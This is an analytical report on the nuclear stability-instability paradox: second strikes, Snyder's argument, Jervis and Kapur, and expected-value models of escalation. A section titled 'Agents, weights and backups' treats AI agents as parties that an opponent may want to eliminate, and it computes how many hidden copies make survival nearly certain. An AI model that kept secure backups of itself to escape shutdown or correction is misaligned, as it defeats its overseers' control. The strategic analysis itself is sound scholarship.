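# The stability-instability paradox and AI agents with secure backups

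## Deterrence, second strikes and backups

The stability-instability paradox comes from the study of nuclear strategy. Two nuclear powers that can each survive the other's best attack and hit back have little reason to start an all-out war. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that this safety may make smaller wars between them more likely. Kurita notes in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* that analysts still use the idea to interpret the rivalries between India and Pakistan, NATO and Russia, and the United States and China. The general question is whether two rivals that cannot eliminate each other are more tempted to make smaller attacks because they have less fear of total defeat.

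The question also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions over time with little step-by-step direction. Software is easy to copy, and an opponent would struggle to eliminate an agent whose copies were out of reach. Judging whether such an agent would be freer to probe and coerce requires ideas that nuclear strategists developed in the 1950s, so this section defines their terms first.

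Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. Let G be what an attacker expects to gain, C the damage that retaliation would do, and q the attacker's estimate of the probability of retaliation. The threat deters when q × C is greater than G. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study of how wars escalate, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which adds to the expected loss, from deterrence by denial, which removes the expected gain by showing that the defender can defeat the attempt. According to the study, threats of punishment may lack credibility in a limited war because the adversary may doubt that the other side would accept the consequences of carrying them out, especially when the adversary has more at stake. C may then be enormous while q is close to zero.

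All-out conflict is the highest level of violence available to the two sides, which between nuclear powers means a general nuclear exchange. Limited conflict covers fighting, sabotage and coercion that both sides keep below that level. Military writers often define limited conflict more narrowly. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, counts a conventional conflict as limited if guerrillas or proxies fight it, or if regular armies fight it without crossing an official border on a scale that threatens the loser with catastrophic defeat. Software agents have no obvious counterpart to borders and regular armies, so the broader definition suits them better.

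Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes three kinds. Combatants escalate deliberately to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. They escalate inadvertently when they do something they consider minor but the enemy sees it as crossing a threshold. They escalate accidentally when, for example, a crew bombs the wrong target. Deterrence directly addresses only deliberate escalation. To avoid inadvertent escalation, each side has to know the other's thresholds, and to avoid accidents, each has to control its own forces.

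### Striking second

A first strike, in the strict sense, is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's means of retaliation before the opponent can use them. A secure second strike is the ability to absorb an opponent's best attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. His central claim in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) was that deterring an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it". He was arguing against the many commentators in the 1950s who overlooked the difference between the two kinds of strike and assumed that once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, neither would dare to attack.

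Wohlstetter took up an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, in which the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, the chance that one of them would survive an attack of that size was on the order of one in a million. Ten bombs could do terrible damage if delivered, but the first strike would almost certainly destroy the bombers before the United States could use them.

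Survival was also only one of six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear. It had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, decide to retaliate and communicate that decision, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters. If a force had an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, it would clear all six about one time in four.

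Spreading the bombers over more bases did not solve the problem, because destroying a squadron cost much less than maintaining one. Wohlstetter put the cost of a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, at perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. A single intercontinental missile costing about sixteen million could destroy an unprotected squadron at its base. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the squadron cost at least ten times as much as the missiles needed to destroy it.

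If each side can destroy the other's forces by shooting first, each also has a strong reason to do so, even when neither wants a war. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western. The economist Thomas Schelling developed it into a theory of how fear of attack could itself cause an attack. Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's essay collection *Strategic Stability* (2013) that American analysts arrived at the idea by assuming, with little evidence, that Soviet leaders would respond to vulnerability as American ones did. The assumption may still have been right. Kurita writes that Moscow was keenly aware of its own vulnerability and in the 1960s developed a doctrine that envisioned a large preemptive strike.

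Wohlstetter's distinction between owning weapons and owning weapons that would survive an attack has held up better than his forecast for the early 1960s. He expected a vast increase in the attack the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning, and he thought the United States might at critical moments lack the power to deter it. By Gerson's account, the supposed Soviet leads in bombers and missiles turned out to be illusory, and the United States emerged from the decade as the stronger nuclear power.

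Submarines came closest to meeting the requirement. In the late 1950s the US Navy argued for what it called finite deterrence, the idea that a small force safe from surprise attack would deter better than a much larger force of which only a remnant would survive. Gerson quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke, then head of the Navy, on a second benefit, "time to think in periods of tension". A president whose missiles were safe at sea would not have to decide within minutes whether a warning was genuine.

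According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *George Washington III (SSBN-598)*, the submarine George Washington launched the first Polaris missile from under water on 20 July 1960, and a second missile fired the same day came down 1,100 miles away. The submarine began its first patrol on 15 November 1960 with sixteen missiles aboard, according to Early's *Navy Commemorates 50th Anniversary Of First SSBN Deterrent Patrol* (2010). The patrol ended in January after 66 days submerged, and a second crew took the boat out again within weeks. An attacker would have had to locate the submarine to destroy it, and Schelling recalled that American planners believed at the time that the system was immune to detection.

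Wohlstetter had already granted Polaris this advantage, but he argued that mobile platforms had severe trouble with the third hurdle. An enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the centers that sent the orders. A submarine could then survive an attack but fail to retaliate because it never received the order to fire.

### What strategic stability means

The phrase "strategic stability" grew out of this work, and writers have used it in several senses since. Schelling, in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's collection, traced "stable" to elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. In a later chapter, James Acton reports how Edward Warner, an American defense official who took part in the New START arms control talks, sorted these senses by breadth.

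In Warner's narrowest sense, strategic stability means that no one has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). Kurita uses roughly these two conditions, and the PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter on how national interpretations differ, takes Warner's wording as its baseline because it closely follows a joint Soviet-American statement. Other writers use the term for the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states or, most broadly, for a regional or global order in which states live in peace. Acton prefers a definition narrower than any of Warner's, in which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first *out of fear that the other is about to do so*. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's legacy, concludes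 that no clear definition ever emerged, although the core idea, that neither side should be able to eliminate the other's nuclear force by attacking first, was easy to grasp.

Whether the paradox makes sense depends on how strategic stability is defined. If it means that nuclear powers do not fight each other, the claim that it encourages small wars contradicts itself. Acton's definition avoids this contradiction but excludes some dangerous cases, such as a government using a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat in a conventional war when it does not fear an imminent nuclear attack.

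Kapur uses "strategic stability" to describe how unlikely a conventional conflict is to escalate to the nuclear level, and he maintains that this was the term's original meaning in the paradox. Here the term has a slightly broader meaning, to include rivals without nuclear weapons. It means a low probability that a limited conflict will grow into an all-out one. Kapur adds that the probability of escalation depends on decision-makers' perceptions, which can change, and is not an objective fact.

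Two powers can both have secure second strikes and still lack strategic stability in this sense. If both have undetectable submarines, neither has a reason to open a war with a disarming attack, but a border clash between them could still escalate through misjudgment or accident. Wohlstetter made a version of this point in 1958 against people who reasoned that little wars were likely and general war improbable. He objected that the two probabilities were not independent, because a limited war involving the major powers was "explosive" and raised the likelihood of a general one. He nonetheless agreed with them that strategic deterrence could not answer limited provocations.

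### Agents, weights and backups

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* observes that analysts increasingly apply the standard of stability to cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence. They usually treat AI as equipment that a state owns. An AI agent with backups raises a different problem because the agent is itself one of the two parties, and the other (a government, a company, perhaps another agent) may want to get rid of it.

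Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Surrounding software turns some of that output into actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next step. This loop can run for minutes or days.

The model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers that developers set through training. During training, a large cluster of computers repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Training is expensive, but it produces a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and can run many instances of it at once. The agent also includes its instructions, its record of past work and the passwords for the accounts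 it uses. An operator who wants a restored agent to continue where the old one stopped has to store this data too.

A backup is a stored copy of an agent that someone can restore by loading the files onto suitable machines and starting the program. Digital copying loses nothing, and the holder can compute a short fingerprint of the file to check that no one has altered it. If an attack destroys every running instance, the restored agent has the same weights, and so the same abilities, and lacks only what the destroyed instances had recorded since the last copy.

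A person cannot be restored from a backup, because no one knows how to read out the state of a brain and write it into another body. A missile comes somewhat closer, since a factory can build another from the same drawings, but the replacement takes materials, money and months, and it may arrive after the war is over. Philosophers might dispute whether a restored AI agent is the same agent, but the distinction would matter little to an opponent who wanted to eliminate it.

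A secure backup is one that an opponent cannot find, destroy or corrupt. An attack that destroys the original is likely to destroy a copy kept in the same data center under the same administrator's password. Wohlstetter drew the same distinction between ten bombers on the ground and a force that will survive an attack.

Backups resemble submarines first because they can be hidden, and an attacker who does not know where a copy is cannot target it. Copies also avoid the cost ratio that worked against dispersed bombers. Making one more copy of a 200-gigabyte set of files takes a drive and some hours of transfer, and the opponent then has to carry out one more search. Suppose the opponent has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying any given copy, independently of the others. With ten copies, at least one survives about 65 percent of the time, and with fifty copies, more than 99 percent.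 These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, because copies that share a password or a software flaw can all be lost together.

An opponent of an AI agent with secure backups cannot count on ending the conflict with a single attack, just as a nuclear power cannot when its rival has submarines at sea. Unlike a submarine, however, a stored backup carries no weapons with which to retaliate.

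## Snyder's argument that safety at the top can invite fighting below

Snyder made his argument in a short passage of "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", a 1965 essay in a collection edited by Paul Seabury. Some writers of the 1950s had claimed that nuclear deterrence made the traditional balance of power, in which states checked one another with armies and alliances, obsolete. Snyder thought that nuclear weapons had instead added a balance of terror to the older balance. The two work on different principles and can be described separately, but in practice each affects the other.

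Snyder starts with what he called a "full first-strike capability", the ability to destroy so much of the opponent's nuclear force that the attacker could tolerate the retaliation. A side with this ability can credibly threaten to answer a conventional invasion with an all-out nuclear attack, because carrying out the threat would not be suicidal. The other side then has a reason to strike first, like a gunman in Wohlstetter's duel. A small war could therefore quickly become a total one, so both governments have good reason to avoid small wars.

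When both sides have a secure second strike, a threat to answer a smaller attack with all-out war loses most of its credibility, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Neither side has to fire early to save its weapons, either. Snyder concluded, in a passage that Kurita quotes, that two powers in this position "will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war" than if the strategic balance were unstable. He applied the same reasoning to the limited use of nuclear weapons, so the lower levels of violence in his argument include a few nuclear strikes on a battlefield as well as conventional fighting.

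Snyder was reporting an idea already common in the strategic writing of his day, and he allowed that safety at the top could also discourage fighting below. If neither side can end a war with one blow, a small war has more room to escalate gradually, and governments that fear this may avoid the small war as well. Snyder thought the emboldening effect was probably stronger, but that it needed heavy qualification because states probably fear gradual escalation to all-out war nearly as much as a sudden all-out strike.

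The idea had been in print for about a decade before Snyder's argument. In a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) credit the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart with a clear statement of it in 1956. They also note that Snyder discussed the logic without using the name "stability-instability paradox". Schelling and Morton Halperin made the same point about arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They reasoned that if fear of a spiral to total war helps to prevent local wars, then agreements that make the spiral less likely may make local wars more likely. They added that this could be "a reasonable price" for greater insurance against total war.

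An agreement can make total war less likely even if it leads to more local wars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it cuts the chance of a local war becoming total from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, but the rivals then fight five local wars in a decade instead of one. The chance of total war over the decade still falls from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent. Local wars would have to become about ten times as frequent before the agreement increased the overall chance of total war. The people living where the local wars are fought would suffer the harm from the extra fighting, and they might judge the agreement differently from the governments that made it.

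### Jervis, Glaser and the defense of Europe

The American political scientists Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser gave the argument the form that many later scholars cite. Jervis wrote in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that the more stable the military balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels. He returned to the idea in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), and Glaser took it up in *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990). In Kapur's summary of the two later books, strategic stability makes a conventional war less dangerous to start because the war will probably stay conventional, and this makes such wars more likely.

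American strategists worried about this mainly because of Western Europe, where they assumed the Soviet Union and its allies had the stronger conventional forces. The United States had promised to answer an invasion there with nuclear weapons, but keeping that promise would have been suicidal once enough Soviet missiles could survive an American attack and reach American cities. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not accept a degree of stability that ruled out its own first use of strategic nuclear weapons. Many others also wanted a riskier balance, though Kroenig and Trager note that they avoided the word "destabilize" and spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a global nuclear one.

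Kurita describes how Glaser sorted the proposed remedies into three schools. The damage limitation school wanted to escape mutual vulnerability by combining attacks on Soviet nuclear forces with defenses against whatever survived, to make the American threat believable again. The military denial school accepted mutual vulnerability but wanted a range of smaller nuclear options so that the West could fight and win a limited nuclear war. The punitive retaliation school thought neither was necessary, because even a slight risk that a war in Europe would grow into a general nuclear war against the wishes of both sides was enough to deter an invasion.

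Jervis defended this last position in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). He granted that the paradox sounds obviously right, because a state that would be destroyed in an all-out war cannot credibly threaten to start one over a limited provocation. But he argued that this reasoning would hold only if the levels of violence were "hermetically sealed" from one another, and leaders know that they are not. A commander may act without orders, or a government may misread a warning. Schelling called the resulting pressure "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can rationally carry out a limited response because it will probably not lead to all-out war, but the opponent still has to fear the response because it might. Jervis concluded that the United States could accept invulnerable Soviet missiles without abandoning its allies.

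Even so, Jervis accepted part of the paradox. If leaders came to believe that confrontations were quite safe, he wrote, they would feel freer to provoke them, and too much stability "could make the world safe for coercion and violence". He doubted that arms control could produce that much stability, because large military organizations are complex and human affairs are unpredictable. He and Gray therefore disagreed mostly about the size of the remaining risk. Both accepted that an attacker who expected no escalation would be harder to deter.

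### When a limited attack pays

A simple calculation shows how small the remaining risk has to be. Suppose a government is considering a limited attack. If the conflict stays limited, the government gains G, after subtracting the costs of the fighting. There is a probability p that the conflict becomes all-out, in which case the government loses L. The expected value of the attack is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

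and the attack pays when this is above zero. Rearranging gives a threshold, p* = G / (G + L). A government that weighs only expected gains and losses will attack if p is below p* and hold back if p is above it.

If G is 10 and L is 1,000, both invented values, the threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1 percent. When the chance of all-out conflict is 5 percent, the expected value is 9.5 − 50, or −40.5, and the government holds back. When the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected value is 9.95 − 5, or +4.95, and attacking is worthwhile. The government's aims and the disaster it risks are the same in both cases, so its decision changes only because the disaster is less likely. Snyder argues that secure arsenals lower p in this way, since neither side would deliberately escalate to a war that would destroy it.

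But secure arsenals also raise L. A government that could destroy most of its opponent's weapons in a first strike might hope to come through an all-out war with tolerable damage, but it loses that hope when the weapons are sure to survive. If L rises to 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent, and an attack with a 0.5 percent chance of all-out war is no longer worthwhile.

| Loss in all-out conflict (L) | Chance of all-out conflict (p) | Expected value of the attack |
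|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | −40.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | +4.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | −40.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | +4.995 |

When L is much larger than G, the decision depends almost entirely on whether p × L is smaller than G. A tenfold rise in the loss cancels a tenfold fall in the probability, so the first and third rows are nearly the same. The paradox therefore holds only if security reduces the chance of escalation by a larger factor than it increases the damage, which the logic of deterrence does not guarantee.

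The two quantities also depend on different arsenals. Suppose country A is considering a limited attack on country B. If A's missiles are safe, B would destroy itself by replying with all-out war, so p falls. If B's missiles are safe, A cannot hope to disarm B if the fighting spreads, so L rises. B's safe missiles also lower p somewhat, because B does not have to launch them in haste to avoid losing them.

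The loss L has a ceiling, which favors Snyder's argument. Once an opponent's surviving missiles could destroy all of a country's cities, making those missiles safer adds little to L but may continue to reduce p. If so, the first steps toward secure arsenals could make governments more cautious, and later steps could make them bolder.

Other theorists think that nuclear weapons restrain states in all kinds of crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) contrasts the paradox with this view, known as the theory of the "nuclear revolution". One of its advocates, John Mearsheimer, wrote that these weapons make states "more cautious about using military force of any kind against each other". In the terms of the model, he expects the loss L to be so large that even a very small p deters.

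### What more detailed models add

In the simple model p is fixed, but a real attacker chooses how far to go, and a larger attack usually carries a larger risk. Powell (2015) includes this choice in a model of brinkmanship, which means pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster. The challenger can use more military power, but doing so raises the risk of escalation. Powell calls the strategic balance less stable when this trade-off is sharper. One of his main results is that challengers use less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

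When an attacker can choose among actions, making every action safer can increase the total danger. Suppose that the loss from all-out war, L, is 1,000, and a government can either raid a border post for a gain of 2, with a 0.1 percent chance of all-out war, or seize a province for a gain of 10, with a 5 percent chance. The raid is worth about +1 and the seizure −40.5, so the government chooses the raid. Now suppose greater stability cuts the risk of each action to a tenth. The raid is worth +1.9 and the seizure +4.95, so the government seizes the province and runs a 0.5 percent risk of all-out war, five times the risk it ran before. Jervis made a similar point when he wrote that greater stability would permit leaders, and perhaps require them, to act more boldly in a crisis to create the level of danger they wanted.

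Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models conventional forces as affecting both the balance of power and the length of a war, and a longer war leaves more time for an accidental nuclear exchange. With the earlier values of 10 and 1,000, suppose that each month of fighting carries a 0.5 percent chance of such an accident. A one-month war then has an expected value of 4.95. A two-month war has a cumulative risk of just under 1 percent and an expected value slightly below zero. After a year, the cumulative risk is nearly 6 percent. A government that expects a quick victory may therefore start a war it would have avoided if it had predicted the length correctly.

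Kroenig and Trager explain p by the choices of both sides. In their game, two states disagree over how to divide something, and each learns how damaging a conventional war would be. Either may start one. If a war starts, both decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons. How well a state would fare in a nuclear war it started depends on how much of the other's arsenal would survive.

Suppose one state could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Once a conventional war began, the rival would expect that strike and would rather launch its weapons than lose them. The first state would expect this and have even more reason to strike. Both can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If both arsenals are secure, neither state has this reason to launch first. A state that is unhappy enough with the status quo can then fight a conventional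 war, and neither side will want to turn it into a nuclear one.

In this game, once the dissatisfied state's temptation to strike first has fallen far enough, reducing it further does not change the chance of conventional war. The game also has a second equilibrium (a set of mutually consistent strategies), in which both sides are expected to launch over any challenge, so nobody makes one. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have fought small conflicts with each other. They acknowledge that other reasonable assumptions produce no paradox. In some models of bargaining under uncertainty, a nuclear advantage makes its owner more aggressive, so an unstable balance leads to more conventional and nuclear wars. If nuclear war comes about by chance, instability can encourage a weaker state to attack because the stronger one is afraid to press its advantage. Kapur develops this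 objection for South Asia.

Their statistical test supports the paradox more strongly than their model does. They examined pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992 and called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. A move from an unstable to a stable balance was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute, a category that ranges from threats of force to war. But the sample contained only 46 such disputes. Stability was also measured as yes or no and changed once for many pairs, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes between them at the time.

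Bailo and Goldsmith (2022), in *Ignore the Paradox*, judge the evidence for the paradox to be "very flimsy". They cite a 2015 study by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, who found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less likely to engage in low-level conflict than other pairs. They also cite their own comparative study of the years 1954 to 2010, in which only the 1999 war between India and Pakistan fitted the theory. Bell and Miller's comparison does not quite address Snyder's claim, which was about more and less stable balances between nuclear powers. Averaging over all nuclear pairs could hide a difference between them. The statistical work therefore leaves the paradox unproven, and there are too few nuclear rivalries for better methods to help much.

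### What has to be true for the argument to work

The models and objections suggest that Snyder's argument depends on four conditions. If any of them fails, secure arsenals give no particular reason to expect more lower-level fighting.

The paradox requires mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side has a secure second strike and both know it. Snyder included this knowledge in his own statement of the argument. A government that wrongly believes it could disarm its opponent may still escalate, and one that wrongly believes its own force is exposed may still fire early. In Kroenig and Trager's game, doubt about either side's ability to strike back is enough to prevent conventional war, so a single secure arsenal would not produce the paradox.

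There must be a dispute worth fighting over, so G has to be positive compared with leaving things as they are. Jervis criticized arms control theorists for concentrating on the vulnerability of weapons when states go to war for political objectives. He pointed out that nobody worried about British forces being vulnerable to an American attack. He also argued that a state's expectations about peace affect its decision, since a content and optimistic government has little to gain from even a safe attack. Kurita similarly describes the paradox as creating leeway that a dissatisfied power may or may not use.

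The attacker needs usable means below the top level, meaning forces that can win something without all-out war. Kurita explains that when nuclear threats cancel out, the rivals are in roughly the same position as if neither had nuclear weapons, and the stronger conventional army has the advantage. In Cold War Europe, the argument therefore depended on an estimate of the conventional balance. Jervis assumed for the sake of discussion that the Soviet Union could conquer the continent if nobody used nuclear weapons, but noted that experts hotly disputed this. A defender with adequate conventional forces can deter by denial, which reduces G whatever happens to p.

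**Limits that both sides recognize.** A limited attack is safe only if the attacker knows what would provoke a much heavier response and the defender can tell that the attacker means to stop short of it. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that Snyder never said where the lines between low, medium and high levels of conflict lie. Later writers have proposed their own. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, for example, puts one at direct fighting between the nuclear powers' own forces, although India and Pakistan crossed that line in 1999. A government relying on the paradox would have to guess which limits its opponent had in mind, and a wrong guess could escalate the conflict by accident.

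Theorists disagree about whether such limits can hold. Kilgour and Zagare, who study escalation with game theory, describe a school that sees it as partly automatic and largely outside human control, so that limited conflicts tend to grow until they are unlimited. If that school is right, p is high however secure the arsenals are, so limited attacks are never safe and the paradox disappears. Kilgour and Zagare object that these theorists prejudge the question. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson said his own formal models showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Snyder's argument requires governments that do stop to think, and that expect their opponents to do the same after fighting has started.

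## Two opposite accounts of why limited wars happen under nuclear deterrence

In Snyder's argument, a dissatisfied state attacks because it expects the fighting to stay limited. That state would normally be the stronger one, since it has to win with conventional forces alone. In South Asia, however, Pakistan, the weaker nuclear power, started most of the cross-border fighting in the years around 2000. It armed and trained insurgents in Indian-held Kashmir, and in 1999 it sent its own soldiers across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir.

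In 2005, Kapur reviewed the explanations for this violence and found that scholars almost unanimously attributed it to the stability-instability paradox but gave contradictory accounts of how the paradox worked. Šumit Ganguly attributed the violence to a "fear of nuclear escalation", and Lowell Dittmer gave the same reason. Kenneth Waltz thought almost the reverse, that "the impossibility of fighting at high levels" made it possible to fight at low ones. Scott Sagan likewise traced aggressive behavior to a belief that a stable nuclear balance let a state attack with impunity. Kapur distinguished writers who stressed the danger of escalation from those who stressed its absence, but he did not claim that they formed two worked-out schools.

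This report calls the two accounts the red-line mechanism and the shield mechanism. In the red-line mechanism, limited aggression becomes more common because the attacker thinks escalation is unlikely as long as it respects known limits. In the shield mechanism, limited aggression by the weaker side becomes more common because the stronger side fears that a heavy reply would escalate. A greater risk of nuclear war should therefore discourage red-line attacks but encourage shield attacks, and a government that mistakes one mechanism for the other could adopt a policy that causes the wars it wants to prevent.

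### A strong attacker that expects no escalation

A red line is a limit that both sides expect would bring a much heavier response if crossed. An attacker that stays below the line can avoid that response, but this does it little good unless it can also win the limited war. Kapur illustrates this by imagining Cold War Europe with the balance of armies reversed. If the Soviet Union had been the weaker side, a low risk of nuclear war would not have tempted it to invade, because it would have lost the conventional war. NATO would probably not have attacked either, since it wanted to hold Western Europe, not take the East. The red-line mechanism therefore needs an attacker that has stronger conventional forces and is unhappy with the existing borders.

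American policy followed from this diagnosis. The United States kept ground troops in Europe partly as a trip wire, so that an invasion would automatically draw it into the war. It also placed short-range nuclear weapons where an advancing army would either come under their fire or overrun them. Both measures raised the chance that a conventional war would turn nuclear, which makes sense only if that risk deters attack.

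Writers still use the paradox in the red-line sense. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, extends it to wars in which one side has no nuclear weapons, such as the war in Ukraine. Park argues that the nuclear balance between Russia and Ukraine's backers forms a "strategic ceiling" that prevents a global war but permits a long conventional one. The same facts also fit the shield mechanism. Russia is stronger than Ukraine but has weaker conventional forces than NATO as a whole, and NATO may have stayed out of the fighting because it feared a nuclear reply.

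### A weak attacker that relies on the danger

Kapur argues that conditions in South Asia reverse those in Cold War Europe, because the state that wants to change the border is the weaker one. Pakistan could hold its own at first, since the two armies were roughly equal near the border and India's peacetime forces were so dispersed that Pakistan might even have had the larger force there for a few weeks. But India had nearly twice as many active-duty soldiers and about twice as many combat aircraft. By the estimates Kapur uses, India could bring about 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21 within three weeks, and 28 within six. Over some months it could cut Pakistan's main lines of communication and take important territory.

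If both governments were sure that such a war would stay conventional, Pakistan would have little protection from it. India could answer a raid or a land grab with a full-scale offensive, so Pakistani leaders would have strong reasons not to attempt either. Strategic stability in Kapur's sense would therefore make Pakistan cautious and India bold. Because Pakistan has instead been bold and India restrained, he concludes that nuclear escalation must be a serious possibility once the fighting becomes full-scale.

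According to Kapur, the danger of nuclear war also helps the weaker side because it may draw in foreign governments that would otherwise ignore a border dispute. Pakistan wanted outside mediation over Kashmir and India refused it, so a risky attack could bring Pakistan a better settlement than it could get by negotiating alone. This raises the expected gain from attacking, whatever India does, but it depends on the outsiders siding with the attacker or at least staying neutral. In 1999 they did neither, and Pakistan was diplomatically isolated.

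Kapur adds that if the balance were so unstable that even a small attack would probably cause immediate nuclear escalation, nobody would risk one. His mechanism requires the risk of nuclear escalation to be low at the start of a conflict and much higher later, after the stronger side has replied with everything short of nuclear weapons.

### When a full reply is worth the risk

The defender's decision can be put as a short calculation. Suppose a weaker state seizes some territory. The stronger state that held it can tolerate the loss or reply with its full conventional strength. Let B be what the full reply would gain the defender compared with tolerating the attack. Let q be the probability that the reply leads to all-out conflict, and let N be the cost of that outcome, measured as the whole drop from a successful reply to a nuclear war. The expected value of the full reply is

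B − q × N

and the reply pays only if q is below B / N.

If B is 50 and N is 5,000, both invented values, the limit is 1 percent. At a q of 0.8 percent, the reply is worth 50 − 40, or +10, and the defender fights. At 1.2 percent, it is worth 50 − 60, or −10, and the defender puts up with the attack. A change of 0.4 percentage points reverses the decision, so the weaker state can be safe without making nuclear war likely, as long as it raises the probability above the limit.

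The attacker has to consider both q, the chance that a full reply by the defender leads to all-out conflict, and r, the chance that the small attack itself sets off all-out conflict at once. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if the defender tolerates the attack, loses 200 if it suffers a full conventional reply, and loses 5,000 in all-out conflict.

| Chance that the small attack escalates at once (r) | Chance that a full reply escalates (q) | Defender's better choice | Expected value of attacking |
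|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.8% | Full reply | about −241 |
| 0.05% | 1.2% | Tolerate | +7.5 |
| 1% | 10% | Tolerate | about −40 |

The attacker gains from attacking only in the middle row. In the top row, the defender isn't frightened enough to hold back. In the bottom row, the defender would hold back, but the attacker is too frightened to begin, which is Kapur's point about extreme instability. With these numbers, the shield works while r stays below about 0.2 percent and q stays above 1 percent.

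Snyder's argument uses a single probability of escalation, so it leaves out this difference between the start of a conflict and its later stages. A strong attacker wants both r and q to be low, because it does not fear a full conventional reply and would gladly fight on. A weak attacker wants r to be low and q to be high. Both mechanisms depend on a small attack not causing a nuclear war immediately, which may be why scholars could discuss them under one name, but the first requires a low q and the second a high q.

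### Why the risk does not fall to zero

The shield has a problem that the United States also faced in Europe. If India can survive a Pakistani nuclear strike and retaliate, Pakistan would be destroying itself by launching its weapons. India might conclude that Pakistan would never do it, and q would be close to zero.

A state close to catastrophic conventional defeat has less left to lose, which partly explains how its threat to use nuclear weapons could be credible. Schelling's explanation, which Jervis relied on in the case of Europe, does not require anyone to choose nuclear war. Schelling (1980) set it out in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, on "the threat that leaves something to chance". Powell (2003) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that a state that cannot credibly threaten a deliberate nuclear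 attack can still credibly threaten to enter a crisis or limited war that might get out of control. The higher the stakes, the more of this risk it can credibly threaten to run.

Schelling illustrated the idea with an example that History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. Two climbers, roped together at the edge of a crevasse, are having a heated argument. Neither can get her way by threatening to jump, because she would die too. But either can move closer to the edge, where the footing is poor. Each step makes it a little more likely that both will fall, and the other climber has to decide whether winning the argument is worth the risk.

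Brinkmanship between states works in the same way. Each government can give in, or hold on a little longer and accept slightly more risk in the hope that the other will give in first. Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. The limit B / N in the calculation above is the defender's resolve. Resolve is higher when a state cares more about the dispute and lower when it expects a worse catastrophe. Powell also explains that leaders who engage in brinkmanship need not be eager to run risks, though this is a common misreading, because they may hate the risk and still hate backing down more.

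In his analysis, no crisis occurs if both states know which of them is more resolute, because the less resolute one can see that it will eventually back down and prefers to do so before running any risk. Crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a weak attacker only if the defender believes the attacker might hold out longer.

That belief depends partly on what the defender threatens to do. In the example above, an attacker that could end the fighting by withdrawing would give up only the 10 it hoped to gain, so it would accept a risk of no more than about 0.2 percent. The defender would accept 1 percent and would win the contest. But an attacker that faced a conventional defeat costing 200 would accept about 4 percent, and the defender would give in first. The shield is therefore stronger against an offensive that threatens the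 weaker state's survival than against one that lets that state withdraw easily.

Historians have questioned whether wars get out of control in this way. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* quotes Marc Trachtenberg's objection that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one reading of a single episode, the crisis of July 1914. If governments control events more firmly than Schelling supposed, q depends almost entirely on whether a losing state would launch deliberately. Powell concedes that Schelling's work was mainly theoretical and points to later research on accidents and the command of nuclear forces, which has done much to fill the gap. That research has found ways control could fail, but no nuclear war has begun that way, so nobody has a reliable figure for q.

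But leaders can act on a risk that nobody can measure. Powell cites Trachtenberg's own study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which found that leading officials believed nuclear war could start without a calculated decision by either side. They accepted some of this risk and used it to influence Soviet choices. The shield works if the defender's leaders hold such a belief when they decide how to reply.

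### The same risk can restrain either side

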